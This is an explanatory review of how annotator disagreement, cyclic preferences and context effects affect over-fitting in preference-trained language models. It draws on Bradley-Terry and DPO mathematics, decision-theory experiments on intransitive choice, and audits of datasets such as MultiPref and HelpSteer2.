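# How annotator disagreement, cyclic judgments and context effects shape over-fitting in preference-trained models

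## Preference training, disagreement and the meanings of over-fitting

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and writing good answers by hand is slow, but most people can read two answers and say which is better. Developers therefore collect thousands of these choices and train the model on them, mostly with a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

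Annotators disagree with each other, a single annotator may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a choice can depend on what else is shown. Most preference-training methods still reduce these judgments to one number per answer. When the trained model behaves badly, researchers tend to say that it has over-fitted, but they use the word for at least four different things.

### From a choice to a trained model

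Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. The model writes two answers, and an annotator (a person, unless the text says AI judge) picks the better one. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that this might have changed. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. One of those answers was wrong, whereas the wine question leaves more room for taste. For the wine question, suppose answer A is two sentences long, B is a paragraph and C is a full page, and each longer answer is slightly more reliable than the one before.

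A preference label carries little information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal. The chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, so it may still be bad. Many teams new to preference training use AI feedback instead of human labels.

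The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, swapping the layer that predicts words for one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

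The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of log 4, about 1.39, means 80%. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, that is the r with the smallest average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Only differences count, so adding ten to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

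Then comes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy and gives each answer a probability π(y | x). Developers train it to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model π₀, normally the model as it stood before this step:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, over answers sampled from the policy. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

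Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference, and the difference is all that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

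−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, with the policy's log-ratio as the reward.

### What Bradley-Terry rules out

Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 7:3 and 3:2, so A must beat C at odds of 7:2, or 78% of the time. Other conditions on these three rates are weaker. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates, which is 70% here. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. A true rate of 72% would satisfy both conditions but would not fit Bradley-Terry. The model is restrictive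 in general because it has only n−1 free parameters to fit the n(n−1)/2 pairwise rates among n options, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. With ten answers, it has nine parameters to fit 45 rates.

A cycle is a worse violation. If most choices favor A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of rewards can match these majorities, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

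One person can produce a cycle without being careless. An annotator might prefer the more reliable of two answers but pick the shorter one when they seem about equally reliable. This annotator could pick A over B and B over C because each choice is shorter, then pick C over A because the difference in reliability is now big enough to notice. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain intransitive preferences in this way, with different attributes dominating different comparisons.

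A cycle can also come out of a crowd in which everyone is perfectly consistent. The standard example is due to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Split the annotators into three equal groups:

- People in a hurry rank A > B > C.
- Others want the paragraph and would rather read too much than too little: B > C > A.
- The rest want the full page, or failing that the quickest fix: C > A > B.

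If three equal groups of annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. Pooled labels alone can't distinguish these groups from a population of identical annotators who each choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three. The difference shows only when the same annotator labels all three pairs.

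The same ambiguity arises without a cycle. Suppose 80% of labels favour A over B. Four in five annotators may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B, or every annotator may pick A 80% of the time. Heterogeneity refers only to the first case, where annotators have lasting differences in what they prefer, and not to random variation in one annotator's choices. Bradley-Terry assigns a gap of log 4 between A and B in both cases. As Liu and colleagues note, the usual likelihood assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

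Context effects are changes in the choice between two options caused by other options, the order of the options or earlier items. Suppose annotators split evenly between answers A and C, and then a third answer is added that is nearly a copy of C. A plausible result is 50% for A and 25% each for C and the near-copy. The odds of A against C have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options assumes IIA and would predict a third each. Regularity is the milder condition that adding an option never raises the chance that annotators choose an existing one. The near-copy example satisfies regularity, but a decoy might violate it. If the third answer were instead a rambling, inferior version of C, C's share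 could rise from 50% to 60% because C now looks good by comparison. No random-utility model can produce this rise, because in these models each option has a randomly varying utility and the highest one wins, so an extra option can only take wins away from the others.

Pairwise labels do not directly test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) or regularity, because annotators never choose from a set of more than two answers. The order of the answers and what the annotator read shortly before can still affect the labels.

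### Four failures that share a name

**Label memorisation** is closest to what a statistician means by over-fitting. Some labels are accidents, such as a misclick or one annotator's dislike of club soda. A reward model with enough parameters can fit these too, and it then does well on the training labels but worse on new ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) calls this "reward overfitting" and notes that the loss on held-out comparisons can rise after a single pass through the data. More data fixes the problem, provided the labels are new. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

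**Saturation** happens when the observed labels are unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where the true preference for A over B is 80% but there are only a few labels. If all of them favour A, the estimated rate is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can fit only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer has any effect.

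Saturation always occurs with one label per pair. If each label has an 80% chance of favouring A, all of them favour A 51% of the time with three labels (0.8³), 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. Collecting more labels on the same pair therefore makes saturation rarer, unless annotators really are unanimous. Collecting more pairs with one label each does not, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) observes that data are commonly recorded as one choice per prompt. The arithmetic is exact only if each pair has its own free parameters. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, which ties the gaps together to some degree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also argue that a separate reward model offers some protection, which DPO gives up, because in practice developers regularise the reward model and it never reaches the infinite values. They propose identity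 preference optimisation, which replaces the loss with one that has a finite target.

**Misspecification bias** is the error that remains with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to Condorcet's three groups, with equally many labels on each pair, gives A, B and C equal rewards by symmetry, so the model predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. If the comparison of C with A is missing, as can easily happen with sparse data, the model fits the remaining pairs perfectly, with the reward falling by log 2 from A to B and again from B to C. This implies that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

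Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove in general that Bradley-Terry training converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice rates in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. For weak preferences, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this projection discards the entire cyclic part of the log-odds. In Pukdee and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the average error in the predicted choice rates at 131,072 comparisons was 0.028 when Bradley-Terry was true and 0.066 when it was not. The rewards converged to the same target in both cases, so a reward model can converge and still misrepresent the choices it was trained on.

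**Over-optimisation** concerns the policy. The reward model may be fairly accurate on the answers that annotators saw, but training pushes the policy towards answers they never saw. If fuller answers about wine stains tended to win, the policy may learn to write five-page answers. The learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of annotators and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a small model, the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n sampled answers, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty weight). The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did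 not measurably improve the gold score at a given d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to DPO and related methods.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The formula very closely fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the gain by about 41%, but only if the KL budget grows too. The source of the new labels also matters. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that over-optimisation tends to shrink over successive rounds of retraining the reward model on updated feedback.

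Both the gold-model experiments and the √log M law assume that one true reward exists. Real annotators may not share one, which could also affect over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would improve the true score less than expected but never make it fall. In their experiments it did fall, even with a perfectly consistent annotator, so such noise cannot be the only cause.

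We therefore need to diagnose heterogeneity, cycles and context effects separately, asking which of the four failures each one causes and whether a richer choice model removes it. The candidates include Thurstonian models, in which utilities vary according to a normal distribution, mixed models, in which preferences differ between annotators, and models that allow cycles. Richer models would most obviously help with misspecification bias, but they also have more to estimate from the same labels, so they could easily make memorisation worse.

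## Choice experiments on cycles and context effects

Preference datasets seldom contain the same pair twice from the same annotator, so they provide little evidence about whether individuals choose in cycles. Laboratory experiments are better suited to testing this. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have repeatedly asked people the same simple questions, usually about gambles, and checked whether the answers fit a single ranking. Other experiments add a third option to a pair and test whether this changes the choice between the first two.

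### Tversky's gambles

The early experiments found no clear violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce some. His five gambles ran from a, which paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, to e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before it, with a probability 1/24 higher. Each card showed the payoff in digits but the probability only as the black part of a disc.

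Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff. Between a and e, they would notice the difference and choose the higher probability. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, also produced a cycle in the wine-stain example, where the annotator picked the shorter answer unless the other was noticeably more reliable.

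Tversky pre-tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned toward intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Afterwards the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

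In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants whose profiles showed percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again kept those who seemed prone to cycles (15 students) and spaced the profiles to suit each person's threshold for noticing a difference in ability. About 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% that random variation would produce if weak stochastic transitivity held.

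Neither result is a base rate, because Tversky selected the people and tuned the options. The tuning mattered a lot. When he gave the gambles to 36 new students, 13 met the pre-test criterion with the original set, but only 6 did with larger steps in probability and 8 with smaller steps in payoff.

Tversky also proposed a more general explanation, in which people compare options one attribute at a time, give each difference a weight and add up the results. He proved that if three or more attributes matter, such choices are transitive only when every weight is proportional to the difference. Anyone who gives small differences too little weight for their size, or large ones too much, will therefore make cyclic choices among some set of options, even if they ignore no difference entirely. He expected people to compare in this way when a display presents the options attribute by attribute, and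 to judge each option as a whole when the options appear one after the other.

### Cycles or changes of mind

A person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cyclic preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give the example of a professor whose student always offers her two of three meeting places. She picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is A > B > C on Mondays, B > C > A on Wednesdays and C > A > B on Fridays, the same pattern as in Condorcet's three groups. Over the year she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

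Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. Suppose a person draws a ranking at random for every choice. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

P(A beats C) ≥ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − 1

This is called the triangle inequality. The professor's choices just satisfy it, because 1/3 equals 2/3 + 2/3 − 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time, would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time to satisfy it. With up to five options, choice rates that satisfy all the triangle inequalities can always come from a mixture of rankings.

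Tversky's evidence looks much weaker under this test. His first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20. The participant did so three times, a shortfall that chance could easily explain. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one participant. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis, which found that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one.

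They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles: Tversky's at 2007 prices, one with equal expected values, and one with gift certificates as prizes. Only two of the 54 datasets violated the inequalities significantly, fewer than expected from a 5% false-positive rate, and both came from the same person. The test was able to detect violations, since it rejected 77% of randomly chosen alternatives in simulations.

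Counting cycles alone would have been misleading, because the two significant datasets contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while the others contained anywhere from 0 to 55. Part of the problem is that forced choices can produce cycles by chance. If a person is indifferent between three options but has to choose one from each pair, the choices are random and form a cycle a quarter of the time. Most preference labels are forced choices too, so a few cycles among close answers are no evidence of cyclic preferences.

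A single reward cannot fit choice rates like the professor's, whatever their source, but which model to use instead depends on the source. A mixture of several rewards can reproduce the professor's choices exactly, but not those of someone who reliably picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

Such people may exist. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles around a mathematical paradox. In one of their triples, each gamble had three equally likely prizes:

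- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 whatever happened.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the option more likely to pay more in each pair will therefore choose in a cycle.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick made every pairwise choice in eleven such triples twice. Cycles made up 6% of the response patterns in the control triple and between 18% and 59% in the other ten, with the highest share in the triple above. If people drew a new ranking at random for every choice, cycles could make up at most 8/27 of the patterns, or about 30%, so changes of mind alone cannot explain the 59%. The more consistent half of the students also produced more cycles than the less consistent half, though they would be expected to produce fewer if the cycles were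 mistakes. Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the paradox predicts.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) argues that choice rates are the wrong thing to test. Suppose a person spends a third of the time in the cycle X > Y > Z > X, a third in the reverse cycle and a third with the ranking X > Y > Z. This person chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z 2/3 of the time each. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time. A person whose preferences are always transitive can also fail the triangle inequality. Suppose someone always has the ranking X > Y > Z, but errs 10% of the time when choosing between X and Y or between Y and Z, and 30% of the time between X and Z. This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time each,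 but X over Z only 70% of the time, where the triangle inequality requires at least 80%.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a short session, so if somebody gives two different answers to the same question in that time, at least one is an error. With an error rate of e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Once the error rates are known, researchers can use the full pattern of answers to estimate how often each of the eight possible preference patterns over three options occurs, including the two cycles.

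Birnbaum used Butler and Pogrebna's design to ask 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed. However, the rule Tversky had in mind, a lexicographic semiorder, seems to be rare. In earlier tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of this kind.

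Even Butler and Pogrebna's cycles did not replicate well. When 220 psychology students in California faced the four triples that had produced the most cycles, with amounts in dollars and a different display, the same kind of analysis put cyclic preferences at only about 3%.

Response times can also help separate preferences from noise, because people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) count how often a person picked x, and how often y, within one second, within two seconds and so on. If the person picked x at least as often as y within every time limit, then strong leanings towards x were at least as common as equally strong leanings towards y, so the average preference must favour x. This holds for any noise that averages out to zero. It also means that changes of mind like the professor's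 cannot explain a cycle found this way, because a person's average utilities are ordinary numbers and cannot form a cycle.

They applied the method to two existing datasets on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. A loop here is any set of options that a cycle could run through. The method could identify every preference in about 21% of the loops in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of these loops, not of the observed choice cycles, 19% and 14% were truly cyclic. If none of the other loops were cyclic, roughly 4% and 7.5% of all loops would be cyclic. In a revised version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) add that 54% and 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only fast choices, which are the least likely to be noise.

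The most common cycles were of Tversky's kind. People accepted a series of small cuts in payoff for small gains in probability, then undid them all in one large trade. So some people have cyclic preferences, but how many depends heavily on the options and how they are displayed. No experiment gives a rate that applies to other material.

### What a third option does

The wine-stain example illustrates two well-known context effects: similarity, with the near-copy, and attraction, with the rambling decoy. The table adds a third, the compromise effect, again with invented shares. Before the third answer appears, annotators split evenly between the short answer A and the full-page answer C.

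| Effect | Third answer | Share of A | Share of C | Share of third answer | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A near-copy of C | 50% | 25% | 25% | Broken | Holds |
| Compromise | Five pages, so that C is now in the middle | 35% | 45% | 20% | Broken | Holds here |
| Attraction | A rambling, inferior version of C | 38% | 60% | 2% | Broken | Broken |

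In the similarity effect, a near-copy of an answer takes its share of choices mainly from the answer it resembles. This is the least troublesome context effect because a random-utility model can reproduce it if the utilities of similar answers are positively correlated.

The compromise effect, which dates from experiments published in 1989, occurs when adding a new option makes an existing one more popular by turning it into the middle choice. A common explanation is that people avoid extremes or find a middle option easier to justify. The effect always changes the odds between the original options, but it breaks regularity only if the middle option's overall share rises, for example from 50% to 55%.

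Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported the attraction effect. They added a third option, the decoy, that was worse than one of the original options but not worse than the other. Adding the decoy could raise the probability that people chose the option that dominated it, which violates regularity. The effect violates regularity so readily because hardly anybody picks the decoy. The decoy therefore takes almost no share, and any shift in the odds towards the dominating option raises that option's share.

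Marketing researchers have disputed how far the attraction effect extends beyond the laboratory. The standard demonstrations describe products by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. Critics reported in 2014 that the effect typically vanishes when people taste a drink instead of reading about it, or when a photograph conveys the quality of a hotel room. They argued that people who perceive an attribute directly do not make the comparisons that produce the effect. Defenders replied that a decoy works only if people can see that it is inferior and do not already have a firm preference, and that many failed replications did not meet these conditions.

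Both sides hold that the effect depends on how easily people can see that the decoy is worse, so they disagree less than they seem to. An annotator who reads three essays that take different approaches is more like the person tasting drinks. But if one answer repeats another and stops halfway, or is the same program with an obvious bug, it is plainly worse and a decoy effect is more likely. An interface that asks annotators to score each answer for accuracy and style before choosing would also make the task more like the choice between toaster ovens.

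### How context enters preference labels

In a strict pairwise comparison, the annotator sees only two answers. But in many pairwise datasets, annotators ranked several answers at once, and developers then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. Each pair looks like an ordinary comparison in the dataset, although the annotator also saw two other answers when judging it.

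In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, the students also ranked all three gambles in each triple. They were paid according to the order of two gambles drawn at random, so they had good reason to rank honestly. When they faced the same pair a second time, they repeated their choice 68% of the time, but only 47% of choices of the risky Z over the certain Y were preserved in the rankings. In the triple with the most cycles, Z won 129 of 200 direct choices against Y, and 97 of those 129 were reversed when the students ranked Y and Z alongside X. The third option or the task of ranking may have caused these reversals, and pairs taken from rankings are subject to both influences.

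Splitting rankings into pairs also hides cycles. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so its pairs are always transitive, even if the annotator would have chosen in a cycle when shown the pairs separately. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a dataset of rankings whether its annotators have cyclic preferences. If some labels come from rankings and others from separate pairs, the reward model may receive contradictory labels for the same two answers, and will treat the contradiction as noise.

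The order of the answers matters even when annotators compare only two. Tversky randomised which gamble appeared on which side, as did Regenwetter and colleagues. Randomising stops position from systematically favouring one answer, but the fitted reward gap is still distorted. Suppose an annotator would choose A over B 80% of the time if position had no effect, but favours the first answer enough to pick it 73% of the time when both are equally good. This annotator chooses A 92% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. With random order the average is 76%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.13. The result can be worse without randomisation. If answers from a newer model always come second, the reward model can learn to score that model's style lower because annotators favour the first answer.

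Earlier items in a session can also influence a choice. For 21 of Birnbaum's 22 participants, answers to the same question differed more often the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that preferences drift gradually. Labels from one session are therefore not independent, so a thousand labels from a few long sessions carry less information than a thousand spread over many sessions.

In the experiment with 220 students, nearly every question paired a safe gamble with a riskier one that paid more on average, and 89 of the students usually took the safe one. A few questions had an objectively correct answer, such as a choice between a certain $8 and a gamble that paid $8, $9 or $10. After correcting for random errors, the estimated rate of preferring the certain $8 was 45% among these 89 students and about 3% among the others. The 89 may have learned from the run of similar questions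 to pick the safe option without considering the other. An annotator who has seen fifty pairs in which the longer answer was better could pick up a similar habit.

### From gambles to long answers

The rates in these experiments do not carry over to comparisons of long texts. The gambles differ in two or three attributes, and the experimenters chose the spacing between them to encourage cycles. Two answers from a language model differ in accuracy, length, tone, structure and many other attributes, and nobody controls the size of those differences.

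Tversky's theory gives reasons to expect both more and fewer cycles in judgments of model answers. More attributes leave more room for cycles if annotators compare answers point by point. But annotators have to read long answers one after the other, which should encourage them to judge each as a whole, and such judgments are transitive. Only direct counts of cycles in judgments of model answers can settle which effect is stronger.

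The methods are hard to transfer too. Nobody can read the same two essays 60 times and judge them afresh, so researchers mostly can't collect the repeated choices that separate errors from changes of mind. Response times are less informative because they depend largely on the length of the answers. And while a choice between most gambles is a matter of taste, an annotator can be wrong about which of two answers is accurate, and can make the same mistake every time. The true-and-error model would count such a mistake as a true preference.

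Pooled choices can form a cycle even when nobody has a cyclic preference, and that warning does carry over to preference datasets. Whether this happens in a given dataset depends first on how much the annotators differ.

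## How much annotators disagree in preference datasets

Most preference datasets record one label per pair, so disagreement can't be measured. An audit needs several annotators on the same pair and, ideally, a record of who gave which label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse annotators but give each of them different answers to rate. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had to leave PRISM out of an audit because each PRISM conversation has a single participant. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that an update added the individual ones. A newer dataset, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), has many ratings per item, including pairwise preferences, from 2,296 annotators. Such releases remain rare. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, no open model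 as of 2026 has been released with both its full human preference data and its collection methods.

### How the definition changes the figure

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators per pair marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap in these scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

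A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. If each answer must have at least one annotator who significantly prefers it, the order reverses, with 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverging.

Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if annotators drew labels at random from the same overall mix. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version counts each disagreement by its squared distance on the scale. In MultiPref, two annotators who significantly prefer opposite responses therefore add sixteen times as much disagreement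 as two who choose a slight preference and a tie. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 means its weighted disagreement was 73% of what chance would produce.

Ties also make a big difference to measured disagreement. Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref pair were crowdworkers and two were screened experts. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which is possible only because a tie against a win counts as disagreement. Experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for deciding a group's verdict when its two members split. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows the same effect in comparisons of research ideas, where two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. If the interface had forced them to pick a winner, some of their ties would have become arbitrary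 choices.

The share of pairs that split annotators also depends on how many annotators label each pair. Suppose everybody prefers A, but each annotator picks B by mistake 20% of the time. Two annotators will then split on 32% of pairs, three on 48%, four on 59% and five on 67%. These annotators all have the same preference, yet four of them would split on more pairs than the 39% in MultiPref. So we can infer little about heterogeneity from the share of split pairs unless we know how often annotators contradict themselves.

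The same problem affects comparisons between groups. To avoid tie-breaking rules, Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Annotator error alone could explain this without any lasting difference between experts and crowdworkers, since four annotators with identical preferences and a 20% error rate would produce opposite winners on 11% of such pairs, ignoring ties.

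Averages can hide disagreement between annotators. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by expert labels and by crowd labels, and got the same order. Jha suspects that disagreement affects reward models more than rankings because reward models train on individual labels. This is plausible for lasting differences between groups of annotators, but random errors also average out in reward-model training if similar pairs occur often enough.

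### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail or number of examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
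| Underspecified prompt | Each answer fits a different valid reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | One answer has a mistake that annotators miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Assumed expertise of the user | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
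| Compliance against refusal | One answer helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the leading source of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one annotator may prefer a two-sentence answer about a wine stain while another prefers a full page. This differs from the general liking for length that people often use to explain why preference-trained models write long answers.

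Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They developed the categories on 100 examples from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check their agreement, which was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). With samples this small, a share like 38% could easily be off by ten points. More importantly, they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. Answers often differ in length even when annotators agree, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the split. An annotator who picks at random will also split from the others on pairs that differ in length or format.

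One result from Jha counts against the idea that disagreement is mostly indecision between equally good answers. If it were, expert and crowd verdicts should differ less often when one model is much stronger than the other, but they differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models, 50% in the middle group and 51% for the most widely separated models. This isn't a strong test, because the stronger model doesn't give the better answer to every prompt.

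### Asking the same annotator again

The direct way to measure whether annotators contradict themselves is to show them the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

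In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%, the figure used in the calculations above, again ignoring ties. Ten people are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and some of them may really have changed their minds in three days. Still, this much self-contradiction would be enough to produce as many split votes as Zhang and colleagues found, so split votes without a retest are not good evidence of differences in taste.

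Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two model answers and then justified their choice on the next page. In four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps, although nine of these 39 described the manipulation when asked after the task. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the factually wrong alternative as specific and accurate.

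Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct preferences while answering. But the page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to catch the swap. Some who did not report a problem still wrote justifications that matched their original choice. A person can have a real preference between two answers and still forget which one they picked, or trust the website over their own memory.

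Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that many annotations express no preference. They place responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give because the task requires one, although they have no opinion. The idea goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across different wordings. The paper treats measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who did not read the answer, as a separate category.

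Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, where people rate model answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points. They counted two similar items as inconsistent when the same annotator scored them at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, with a minimum of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

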